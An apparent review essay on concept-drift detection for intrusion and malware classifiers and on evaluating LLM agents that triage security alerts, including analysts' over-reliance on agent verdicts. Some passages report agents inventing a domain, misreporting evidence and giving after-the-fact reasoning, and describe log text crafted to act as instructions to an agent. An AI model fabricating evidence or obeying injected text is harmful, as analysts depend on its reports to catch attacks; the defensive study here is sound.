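The model's confidence is a poor substitute for the p-value. *CADE*, by Yang, Guo and colleagues, points out that a classifier divides its confidence among the classes it was trained on. A classifier trained only on harmless traffic, floods and scans may label a new kind of data theft harmless with 95% confidence, because the traffic looks even less like a flood or a scan. The traffic's p-value for the harmless class can still be very low if hardly any harmless traffic looks like it.

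*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) uses p-values to decide which of a malware classifier's verdicts to reject. It sets a threshold for each class, using examples whose correct answers are known. If a new verdict's p-value falls below the threshold for its class, the system withholds the verdict and quarantines the case so that a specialist or another tool can examine it.

Barbero and colleagues found two problems with Transcend. It retrained the classifier once for every training example, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on their data. The original test also imitated drift by joining two separate malware collections. The change between the collections was much sharper than the gradual change the researchers measured in real apps, which made unusual cases easier to spot.

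Their successor, Transcendent, is much faster. Its quickest version sets aside part of the training data as the reference set and trains the classifier once, which took 11.5 hours. The researchers trained the classifier on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on each month of the next four years. Without rejections, it became worse than guessing in less than a year, and its F1 score over the whole period was 0.44. For the verdicts that the quickest version kept, the F1 was 0.76. Another version, in which ten classifiers vote on whether to accept a verdict, reached 0.95. When the quickest version used the classifier's own confidence to reject verdicts, the F1 was 0.39, lower than without rejections.

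The kept verdicts exclude the difficult cases, so some improvement is inevitable. Barbero and colleagues therefore also scored the classifier on the rejected cases. With the quickest version of Transcendent, F1 on these cases was zero in every month, so the classifier would have missed all the malware among them. But F1 ignores harmless apps that a classifier correctly passes, so it doesn't show how many of these people would have had to check for no benefit.

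Transcendent rejected an average of 26 apps a day, fewer than the 80 samples a day that a typical company can label, according to an estimate the researchers cite. But their dataset contains only about 140 apps a day, so Transcendent was rejecting almost a fifth of them. At the same rate, a network with 10 million daily flows would have nearly 2 million to review. A network team would need a threshold that rejects far fewer flows, or would have to review only a sample of the rejected ones.

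### Distance from the known classes

CADE (2021) argues that conformal methods depend too much on the choice of score. With dozens or thousands of features, simple measures of distance become unreliable because almost all flows are far from each other. CADE therefore learns its own measure by training a neural network to compress each flow into a few numbers, so that flows from the same class are close together and flows from different classes are far apart.

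CADE then finds the centre of each class and measures how far the class's members typically lie from it. Suppose the median distance is 2.0 and the typical deviation from that median is 0.4. A new flow at a distance of 4.0 deviates by (4.0 − 2.0) ÷ 0.4 = 5 times the typical deviation. CADE's limit is 3.5, so this flow doesn't belong to the class. If a flow exceeds the limit for every known class, CADE puts it on a list for analysts, with the flows farthest from their nearest class at the top.

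In the network test, Yang and colleagues used harmless traffic and three kinds of attack. They left one kind of attack out of the training data, checked whether CADE would identify it as new, and repeated this for the other two.

| Average over three tests | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADE | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Transcend | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Transcend's recall varied so much between tests that the figures are consistent with two near-perfect results and one complete failure. Barbero and colleagues object that the comparison used an arbitrary score for unusualness and left out Transcend's method of setting thresholds. The data come from the 2018 successor to CIC-IDS2017, in which Liu and colleagues later found many errors. Even the rarest of the three attacks made up 7% of the flows. New attacks are far rarer on a live network, so precision would be much lower there.

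CADE also shows analysts which features make a flow unusual. It looks for the smallest set of features whose replacement with values from a typical flow would bring the unusual flow closer to its nearest class. In a test on one attack, it selected an average of 16 of the 83 features, and replacing them reduced the distance to the class by about 80%. Only 1.4% of the altered flows then counted as members of the class, so the selected features explained much of the difference but rarely all.

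In another test, Yang and colleagues used CADE to choose which cases to label. An Android malware classifier had an F1 of 0.70 on a newer collection of apps. Adding 150 cases chosen by CADE to its training data raised the score to 0.92. Cases chosen by Transcend never raised it above 0.76, even with 250 labels. This is strong evidence that the choice of cases can matter more than their number, though the malware data and the comparison with Transcend have the weaknesses described above.

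On Windows malware from a security company, CADE's F1 for detecting new families fell from 0.97 with five known families to 0.87 with 15. Most of the false alarms were new variants of known families, and some had changed so much that they were farther from the training data than the new families were. An analyst might still want to see those variants, but they would push some of the new families down the list.

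### When normal traffic changes

Transcend and CADE need training examples of each class. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal behaviour, so it can't tell a new attack from harmless new behaviour. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented OWAD, which looks for changes in the traffic as a whole and then selects the cases that best account for the change for people to label.

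OWAD first converts the detector's score for each event into the share of known normal events that look less normal than that event, which is almost the same as a conformal p-value. If nothing has changed, about a tenth of new events should fall into each tenth of the scale. If 30% of this month's events fall into the lowest tenth, normal traffic has probably changed. To check whether the difference is due to chance, OWAD pools the old and new events, divides them at random many times, and counts how often a random division gives a difference as large as the real one.

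If the change is real, OWAD looks for the smallest set of new events that, together with old events that still fit, would reproduce the new distribution. People label only those new events, and engineers then update the detector with the harmless ones.

Han and colleagues tested this on traffic recorded at Kyoto University, using the detector at the core of Kitsune. They report that labelling 5,000 flows once a year was enough. To isolate the effect of case selection, they also retrained the detector in the same way on up to 15,000 labelled cases from each selection method. The results below are given as AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless flow. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

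| Cases chosen by | AUC, 2011 | AUC, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the alert threshold | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Transcendent | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| CADE | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| OWAD | 0.87 | 0.74 |

These differences are small. Picking the cases closest to the threshold requires no special software, yet it came within 0.02 of OWAD in both years. The OWAD paper also had to adapt CADE and Transcendent to a task they were not designed for. Updating the detector at all brought a larger gain, with OWAD's full method raising AUC over an unchanged detector by 0.09 in 2011 and 0.22 in 2013.

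The researchers then tried OWAD on the security logs of a Chinese power-grid company over 18 weeks from October 2021. They reported the number of false alarms on three representative devices.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | – |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

OWAD detected a change on devices B and C. On device B, the number of users and the use of a file-transfer service had changed sharply. On device C, a system update had changed the order in which services started after a reboot. Neither change was an attack. For one device, OWAD selected about 200 log entries, and an operator labelled and explained them in half an hour.

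The trial couldn't measure missed attacks because nobody knew how many there were. This matters because an updated detector can raise fewer alarms by accepting more attacks as normal. In the researchers' test on a supercomputer's logs, updating the detector with cases chosen by Transcendent cut false alarms from 2,404 to 1,508 but raised missed anomalies from 135 to 552. OWAD cut false alarms to nearly the same number, 1,491, and also reduced missed anomalies to 120.

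### Drift research in 2026

*Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) describes a system that identifies household and office devices from their traffic. People label more flows when more flows look changed. In each period, software divides the number of flows that look changed by the highest number so far, then multiplies the result by the maximum labelling budget. If 300 flows look changed and the highest number so far is 1,000, people label 30% of the maximum. Compared with always using the full budget, this cut the share of flows labelled from 0.1% to 0.083% and lowered the F1 score from 0.897 to 0.893.

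On a network with 10 million flows, that would save about 1,700 labels but still require 8,300. The rule also lets one large harmless change reduce labelling for a long time. If a software update makes 10,000 flows look changed in March and a new attack makes 500 look changed in April, people will label only 5% of the maximum in April.

*Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) presents DriftXpert, which picks out individual flows that have changed. On a company network, it found changes in 1,357 of the 42,875 flows sampled in the second month, so people would have to label about 3% of the sample. In a controlled test where few flows had changed, its average recall was 84% and its average precision was 50%.

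That 50% precision may be much worse than it sounds. It is a macro-average, which normally means the average of the precision for changed flows and the precision for unchanged flows. When almost every flow is unchanged, precision for unchanged flows will be close to 100%, so an average of 50% implies that hardly any of the flows DriftXpert marked as changed had really changed. Average precision rose to 82% when the drift was global.

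These results can't be compared directly with those for Transcendent, CADE or OWAD, because the data and tasks differ, but they show that newer methods still depend on people to label the chosen cases. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) argues that attack detection is a worst case for the whole approach of waiting for drift and then reacting, because the drift never stops, attackers cause some of it deliberately, and both the attacks and the ordinary traffic change.

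### Harmless changes and hidden attacks

Reviewers can tell from drift that something has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. The power-grid trial shows how many alarms a reboot can cause. A SOC's alert queue can also look very different after a vendor renames its detection rules, even if the attacks haven't changed. *STRAL* (2026), a study of alert screening, warns that changes in alert identifiers alone don't establish concept drift. Reviewers should therefore check for recent updates, new equipment and staff moves before concluding that the model is failing.

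Statistical tests can miss gradual change. On device A in the power-grid trial, false alarms rose from 14 to 79, but the test found no significant change. The risk grows if a team updates its reference data every month, because each monthly comparison can miss a small shift that becomes large over a year. An attacker could exploit this by slowly increasing the amount of data sent out of the network. Also keeping an old reference set makes such a shift easier to detect, although comparing traffic against it will also pick up a year's worth of harmless changes.

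Rare attacks may not affect these measures. Fifty attack flows among 10 million are 0.0005% of the traffic, too few to change the overall distribution noticeably. A method that scores individual flows is more likely to detect them, but only if the attack looks unusual. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and copies files at the usual time of day may produce flows with ordinary p-values. An attacker who knows that analysts read the strangest cases first could send thousands of strange but harmless connections to fill the top of the list.

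For these reasons, a team that selects cases by drift should still review some events at random. Even 20 a day add up to 7,300 a year, and if reviewers found no attacks among them, the upper bound on the missed share would be about 0.04%. But that figure is an average for the year. A failure that lasted a single week could go unnoticed, because only 140 of the randomly selected events would come from that week.

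## Reviewing language-model agents that investigate alerts

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools such as a log search. It reads an alert, decides what to look up, reads the results, and continues until it writes a verdict with reasons. The software around the model can save every query, result and piece of reasoning as an investigation trace. A traffic classifier gives its reviewer a score and perhaps an explanation, but a trace also shows how the agent investigated. A reviewer can use it to discover that the agent closed an alert after searching the wrong log, even if the verdict was right.

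### One alert from query to closure

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) includes a shortened trace of three agents sharing the investigation of an alert about a successful login to a mail server. The login came from an address inside the organisation's network, and the detection tool had rated its severity at 3 out of 15.

The first agent searched the records and found seven successful logins to one account from one address within three minutes. It inferred that a script was probably using the account, because a person wouldn't log in that often. It proposed escalating the alert, with a confidence of 0.95.

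The second agent received the evidence and the proposal but not the first agent's reasoning. It objected that the records contained no failed login and no login from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The third agent weighed the two positions, found no concrete evidence of an attack, and closed the alert, which was in fact harmless.

The verdict shows only that the system closed the alert with a confidence of 0.90. The trace also shows that the system based this decision on a few login records and the absence of others, so a reviewer can repeat the search and check whether it would have found the missing records if they existed.

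### Empty searches and missed attacks

The study used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, to compare five common ways of organising an investigation. The researchers replayed four days of recorded logs, gave the agent one alert at a time and let it search the logs for context. The study covered 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to attacks.

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
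| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40% |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three investigations and takes a majority vote | 54% |
| Self-Refine | Criticises and revises its own verdict | 51% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 70% |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks, while Chain-of-Verification missed the most despite processing more than six times as much text per alert. The ReAct and Self-Refine figures follow from other totals in the study.

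Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. The other approaches showed a similar pattern. Altogether, 1,148 investigations found no records and ended in dismissal, and 211 of them (18%) concerned attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole sample, so these dismissals were no more reliable than closing alerts at random.

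The researchers didn't vary the search results experimentally, so this link may exist partly because certain attacks leave few records to find. But how an agent searches clearly matters too. ReAct did worse overall than Direct-Prompt, largely because its searches came back empty more often. On the 120 attack alerts for which both found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79.

Asking the model to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate overall. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine made most of its changes without finding any new records, so the model had only reinterpreted the ones it already had. Nobody may look at a dismissed alert again, yet agents using four of the five approaches had found fewer records when they dismissed an alert than when they escalated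 one.

### What AIDA changed

The three agents that handled the mail login belong to AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), which works in rounds. Tsegai and colleagues designed it in response to these failures.

1. The Strategist chooses up to five searches. An ordinary program runs them and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
2. The Strategist proposes a verdict and cites the records that support it.
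3. The Adversary checks the proposal against the records. It can point out a contradiction or name evidence that is missing, but it can't search.
4. The Judge decides or asks for another round, up to a limit of three. To close an alert, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or a search thorough enough to justify closure.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 230 alerts (18.4% of the total) to analysts, only 12 of them harmless. A perfect system would have sent almost as many, since 18.0% of the sample were attacks. The five other approaches sent between 8.5% and 14.0% of all alerts to analysts, and AIDA escalated 23 of the 26 attack alerts that all five had missed.

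AIDA escalated about 1.2% of the harmless alerts. At one large SOC, only 0.01% of alerts came from real attacks. In a real queue with that share of attacks and the same error rates, about one in 120 escalated alerts would be an attack.

The sample was also unusually easy in one respect, because two detection rules for rejected web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody could have written that filter without knowing the answers, but the result is better evidence of AIDA's ability to recognise web scans than of its ability to investigate attacks in general. The researchers also instructed AIDA's agents that an alert's own content may be the only sign of a scan, and refined those instructions on 170 other alerts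 from the same recording.

The debate between agents probably doesn't explain why AIDA missed so few attacks. In a test on 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system. Adding the Adversary and the Judge cut false alarms from five to one, although the difference in overall performance could be due to chance. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, always correctly and always on a harmless alert that the Strategist had decided to escalate. The Judge never caught an attack that the Strategist had missed, and it never requested a second round of debate.

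AIDA's performance also depends heavily on the model it uses. With five other models, its F1 score ranged from 0.10 to 0.95, and one of the two smallest models scored highest. A SOC that changes the model behind an agent therefore has to test the agent again.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that escalates an alert if any of its specialised agents recommends doing so. Several of the researchers work for the vendor Fluency Security. They report a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools, but their system takes about two and a half minutes per alert instead of 45 seconds. They calculate the false-positive rate from alerts that the system judged to need no action, so it is unclear whether it measures false alarms at all. They also don't report how many attacks the system missed.

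No analysts took part in either evaluation. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) did test people working with an agent, but on reported e-mails.

### An agent in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes about 14 months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university. Two doctoral students joined as first-tier analysts, trained like other recruits, and worked regular shifts. They built an agent called the Companion around the routine they had learned, and experienced colleagues could choose to use it during the last four months.

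When an alert concerns a suspicious connection, the Companion looks up the reputation of the outside address and searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it. It then checks the records that link internal addresses to machines, followed by the register of machine owners. Analysts used to copy each result by hand from one system into the next. The Companion drafts a report in the SOC's usual format and displays every query and result.

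The agent's tools could only read data, so a bad investigation could waste time but couldn't block a user or alter a log. The models ran on the SOC's own hardware, which kept sensitive data inside the university. Analysts decided whether to use the agent's draft, what verdict to file and what action to recommend, and closed every ticket themselves.

Six of the ten analysts who worked there during the trial used the Companion, on 108 tickets up to the end of July 2026. Three of the six handled 100 of those tickets. Analysts reused at least part of the draft text on 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 67% and kept its recommendation on 69%, so they evidently found the collected evidence more useful than the conclusions.

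Most of the disagreements arose because the Companion was more cautious than the analysts. It labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule about a Cloudflare tunnel service, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use these tunnels to control infected machines, but students also set them up for their own projects. The analysts knew this, and the Companion couldn't have learned it with any of its tools. The analysts were probably right in most cases, but an intruder's tunnel would have triggered the same alert, and the study can't show whether any of the 15 alerts came from an intruder.

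On seven tickets, the Companion classified an alert as malicious but the analyst judged it harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider six of these disagreements matters of judgment. In the seventh, the alert included a link to a known malware file as background reading, and the Companion reported the file as if it had been on the user's computer. On another ticket, the Companion listed a suspicious domain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the domain had come from. On 12 tickets, analysts had to identify the device, user or content themselves because the Companion's tools had returned no results.

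Analysts used the Companion on only three tickets in the first four weeks of the trial. They would not accept its written account of what it had looked up, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The researchers then changed the software to take a screenshot of each source page, and analysts used the Companion on 105 tickets over the next nine weeks. Familiarity may explain some of the increase. Because the model could write text but not produce images, a screenshot proves that a lookup took place, though not that the agent looked up the right thing.

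Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's standing instructions, including which sources it tried first and when it stopped searching. They did so for 55 tickets, and kept more of the draft on those than on tickets investigated under the original instructions. Two analysts using different instructions can get different investigations of the same alert, so a reviewer needs to know which version was used. The Companion saved this information with each run.

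The trial measured how analysts used the Companion. The Companion's accuracy remains unknown because nobody investigated the same tickets independently, and analysts saw the draft before choosing their verdicts. The estimated time saving of 30–50% is also uncertain because it relies on analysts' recollection of how long tickets took without the tool.

### Whether a second model is an independent check

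A SOC could ask a second model to review the first one's work. How much this adds depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* answers all correlate with each other by ρ, averaging the answers is worth only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.91 between two runs of the same model on estimation questions, and 0.59 between different models. By the formula, three runs of one model are worth about 1.07 independent answers, and one run each of two different models is worth about 1.26. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that larger models are also correlated, with an average of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters.

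Buying the second model from another company may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. The study of estimation questions found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families.

These results come from outside security work, but the 1,247 alerts allow a rough comparison. The five approaches used the same model but searched differently. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed about nine of the same attack alerts, but they all missed 26. At least one approach escalated each of the other 199. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five did would therefore have caught 88% of attack alerts and sent 27% of all alerts to analysts.

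A second model may also accept the output of the first model or a tool. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this on models that audit code for security flaws. They gave the models notes from a code-analysis tool and falsified some of them. Some false notes reported a missing safety check as present, and others reported an existing check as missing. Compared with true notes about the same code, the false reassurances reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models usually looked for the check and found it.

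The models could often have spotted the false reassurances too. When Liu and Gao asked one of them to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false alarms. They then added a step before the audit, in which a separate call to the model checked every note against the code and listed those the code contradicted. With this step, the model caught 66% of flaws in new code despite false reassurances, up from 54%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could have been chance. Merely rewording the tool's reassurances as claims to verify worked well at first but produced no significant gain when the researchers repeated the test on other code.

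In alert triage, "no related activity found" is a reassurance of this kind. Tsegai and colleagues describe one that AIDA wrongly accepted when they tried it on a second recording. An attacker scanning a website requested many different pages, once each. The Strategist searched for one of those pages, found only the request that had raised the alert, and proposed closing the alert. The Adversary and the Judge agreed. A search for everything the same visitor had requested would probably have revealed the scan, but the Adversary couldn't run one.

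A second model is a stronger check on the first model's investigation if it can search the logs itself and has to verify specific claims. If it only reads the first model's summary, it can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence but will probably miss evidence that the first model never looked for.

### Reasons that may not explain the verdict

Reviewers also can't assume that the reasons in a trace produced the verdict. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a study in which models that had used a hint to answer a question mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of cases. According to *Verify Before You Commit* (2026), the reasons agents give for their plans and tool use can be plausible justifications made up afterwards. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that its agents carried out their stated decisions but often drew the wrong conclusions from their own reasoning.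 The measured rate of inconsistency varied tenfold with the method used to read the agents' conclusions, so a single percentage for unfaithful reasoning means little.

The queries and results are better evidence than what the model writes, because the software records them independently. A reviewer can test whether a verdict depends on a particular record by running the investigation again without it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran a similar test with agents on invented office tasks. Some went ahead even when the researchers had withheld the decisive evidence, and a conflicting claim from the requester influenced them more than the missing evidence did.

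The records can mislead an agent too. Outsiders choose some of the text in logs, such as the username in a failed login, and *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) warns that an agent may treat such text as an instruction. Read-only tools limit the damage a manipulated agent can do, but the agent can still recommend closing an alert. An analyst should therefore check the original records before following that advice.

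### A checklist for reading an investigation

These failures suggest four questions for a reviewer to ask before accepting an agent's verdict.

1. **Did the agent search the sources that would have recorded the activity?** The reviewer should check the machine, the account and the period as well as the name of the log. One analyst noticed that the Companion had found nothing because its query covered only one type of security log.
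2. **Does an empty result mean that nothing happened?** *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) distinguishes a search that worked and found nothing from one that failed or returned out-of-date data. Even a search that worked is evidence of inactivity only if the source would have recorded the activity. A quick test is to search the same log for an event that the reviewer knows took place.
3. **Does every important claim point to a record?** *SIR-Bench* (2026), a set of test cases for security agents, uses the term "alert parroting" for reports that repeat the alert without adding evidence. *LEGION* (2026), another test of such agents, gives credit for a finding only if the report contains specific details from the investigation, such as an address or a time. The reviewer should also open the record, since an invented domain looks as specific as a real one.
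4. **Did the agent test another explanation?** It should have looked for something that would be true if the alert were an attack and false if it were harmless, or the reverse.

The mail-login investigation does well on the third question, because the seven logins are all in the records. It does less well on the fourth, because a program on an infected computer could also use a stolen password to log in seven times from inside the network without a failure. The published summary doesn't show whose computer it was or whether the account behaved the same way on other days. Two more searches could have established both.

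## How a model's verdict changes a reviewer's judgment

An analyst has usually read the agent's verdict before working through that checklist, and the verdict can influence the answers. Automation bias, or undue trust in automated verdicts, leads people to miss problems that the system failed to flag (errors of omission) and to follow advice that is wrong (errors of commission). An analyst who closes an alert about a real attack because an agent labeled it harmless has made an error of commission, even though the result is a missed attack.

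The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers found both kinds of error with older automated systems in settings such as aviation. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

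Bad advice can change people's minds about as often as good advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert switched to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The 38 harmful changes are about 7% of all assessments, but that total includes cases where the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among cases where it was wrong. Time pressure didn't make harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

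### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

The best evidence from security work is Bono's randomised trial at Microsoft. It tested an agent that triages e-mails reported by employees as possible phishing, messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files. The 167 participants, professional security analysts from outside the company, each judged 25 e-mails from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had found 11 of the 93 malicious and 82 harmless. The analysts could examine screenshots, attachments, the text of each e-mail and a record of what its links led to.

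Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups.

- **Control group (52 analysts).** They saw the e-mails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Advised group (56 analysts).** They saw the agent's verdict on each e-mail and a short explanation. The e-mails that the agent called malicious came first.
- **Sorted-queue group (59 analysts).** They saw the e-mails in the same order as the advised group, but without the verdicts or any mention of AI.

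The agent had judged all 93 e-mails correctly, so Bono planted errors to see how analysts would respond. To create a false "harmless" verdict, Bono reversed the agent's verdict on a real attack and attached an explanation that suited a harmless e-mail of the same kind. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 carried the explanation for a genuine one. Bono also planted false "malicious" verdicts on harmless e-mails.

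Each analyst's queue contained five e-mails with a "malicious" verdict and 20 with a "harmless" verdict. One verdict of each kind was wrong. The advised group read in the instructions that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were correct. Analysts earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless e-mail. Those who completed the task in good faith received between $35 and $85, depending on their combined ranking for speed and accuracy.

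### What the analysts missed

The table shows how often the analysts' answers matched the agent's verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures show how often people would have given the same answer anyway.

| Agent's verdict | Control group | Advised group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, correct | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, false | 17% | 46% |
| Malicious, correct | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious, false | 48% | 54% |

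About 26 of the 56 analysts who saw a false "harmless" verdict missed the attack (46%), compared with about 9 of 52 in the control group (17%). Each analyst judged only one such e-mail. The gap is 29 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 46. The group that saw the verdict had fewer of the least experienced analysts, who were better at catching attacks in this trial, but this could explain only about one point of the gap.

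For false "malicious" verdicts, the gap was six points and not statistically significant, but the 95% interval runs from about −13 to 24, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Bono concludes that analysts didn't rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and points out that the advised group spent 53% more time on malicious e-mails. But that group saw those e-mails first, when people may have been slower because they were still learning the task.

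The order of the e-mails could also have affected how many attacks reviewers missed. In the advised group, the planted miss always came after the first five e-mails, while in the control group it could come anywhere. The sorted-queue group saw the e-mails in the same order as the advised group but without the verdicts, so its miss rate would show how much the order mattered, but the paper doesn't report it. The verdict is still the most likely cause of most of the gap.

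Liu and Gao similarly found that false reassurances misled language models more than false alarms did. One possible reason is that an alarm gives the reviewer something to check. If the agent reports that a link leads to a fake login page, the analyst can look at the page, but a report that there is no evidence of phishing gives the analyst no particular place to look.

### Sensitivity and willingness to flag

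The advised analysts may have missed more attacks because they had become worse at recognising them or because they had become less willing to flag anything. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that every e-mail arouses some degree of suspicion, and that the reader flags it if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. Attacks arouse more suspicion on average than legitimate e-mails, but suspicion varies within each group, forming two bell curves of the same width that overlap.

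Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A reader with a sensitivity of 0 can't tell attacks from harmless e-mails at all. The decision threshold, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between the averages. A negative threshold means that the reader flags readily, and a positive one means that the reader is reluctant to flag. If *H* is the share of attacks that the reader flags and *F* is the share of harmless e-mails flagged,

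*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Among e-mails that the agent called harmless, the control group flagged 83% of the attacks and 35% of the truly harmless messages. These percentages convert to 0.95 and −0.39, which gives a sensitivity of 1.34 and a threshold of −0.28.

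| Agent's verdict | Group | Attacks flagged | Harmless flagged | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Control | 83% | 35% | 1.34 | −0.28 |
| Harmless | Advised | 54% | 14% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Malicious | Control | 82% | 48% | 0.97 | −0.43 |
| Malicious | Advised | 88% | 54% | 1.07 | −0.64 |

The last two columns are a rough recalculation from the trial's pooled percentages and don't come from Bono's paper. Pooling treats each group as one reader, although its members surely had different thresholds. The planted false alarms also seem to have looked unusually suspicious, since the control group flagged 48% of them but only 35% of the other harmless e-mails. The top two rows therefore aren't comparable with the bottom two.

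Within the top two rows, the threshold rose by 0.77, while sensitivity fell by 0.16, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The advice seems mainly to have made analysts less willing to flag an e-mail. It could hardly have helped them tell these e-mails apart, because all of them carried the same verdict.

Some of that reluctance was reasonable. The advised analysts knew that only about one "harmless" verdict in 20 was wrong. Under the scoring rule, flagging an e-mail raised an analyst's expected score only if the chance of an attack was above 20%, because four points times 20% equals one point times 80%. An analyst therefore needed fairly strong evidence to raise the chance from 5% to 20%. With a sensitivity of 1.18, the best threshold for scoring points was about 1.3, which would have caught only about 23% of the planted misses. The advised group caught 54%, so its members were more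 suspicious of the agent than was best for their scores.

"Automation bias" is therefore a doubtful description of the whole effect. The term implies that people give a verdict more weight than it deserves, and the trial doesn't show that they did. It does show that a verdict that is accurate on average can still lead people to miss attacks they would otherwise have caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm from a missed attack, which in practice may be far more than four times the benefit of correctly closing a harmless e-mail.

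### Closing "harmless" e-mails unread

Bono recommends that analysts review only the e-mails that the agent labels malicious. Microsoft's product already works this way and closes the rest automatically. In the trial, the analysts judged all 25 e-mails, and Bono then calculated what would have happened if the agent had closed those it labeled harmless.

Analysts advised by the agent find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group if the agent makes no errors, as on the original 93 e-mails. They find 3.1 times as many if 20% of e-mails are malicious and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from the shorter queue and 17% from showing analysts the verdicts and explanations. A large gain was almost certain, because only about 12% of the original e-mails were malicious and a perfect agent would leave analysts with roughly an eighth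 of the reading. The measure counts attacks found per minute, so it has no penalty for attacks that the agent closes before an analyst sees them.

Accuracy improves too, mostly because there are fewer false alarms. With an error-free agent, the average F1 score rises from 0.53 to 0.93. With the 80% agent, F1 averages 0.77, but recall averages 70%, compared with 79% in the control group. The difference in recall wasn't statistically significant after Bono adjusted for experience. But under automatic closure, recall can never exceed the agent's, however good the analysts are.

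The trial's figures cast some doubt on Bono's argument that having people review "harmless" verdicts adds little because reviewers tend to agree with them. If 120 of 1,000 reported e-mails are attacks, an agent with 80% precision and recall calls 120 e-mails malicious and 880 harmless, and 24 of the 880 are attacks. The table applies the trial's rates to those 880.

| Treatment of the 880 "harmless" e-mails | Attacks caught, of 24 | False alarms | Analysts' time |
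|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic closure | 0 | 0 | 0 hours |
| Review with the verdict visible | 13 | 120 | 26 hours |
| Review without the verdict | 20 | 300 | 35 hours |

The times assume 1.8 minutes per harmless e-mail in the advised group and 2.4 minutes in the control group. (The paper labels these figures as seconds, but they match its totals for 25 e-mails only if they are minutes.) Reviewing the 120 e-mails that the agent flagged takes about five more hours. Having advised reviewers check every e-mail would therefore take about six times as much work as automatic closure, but would raise overall recall from 70% to about 81%.

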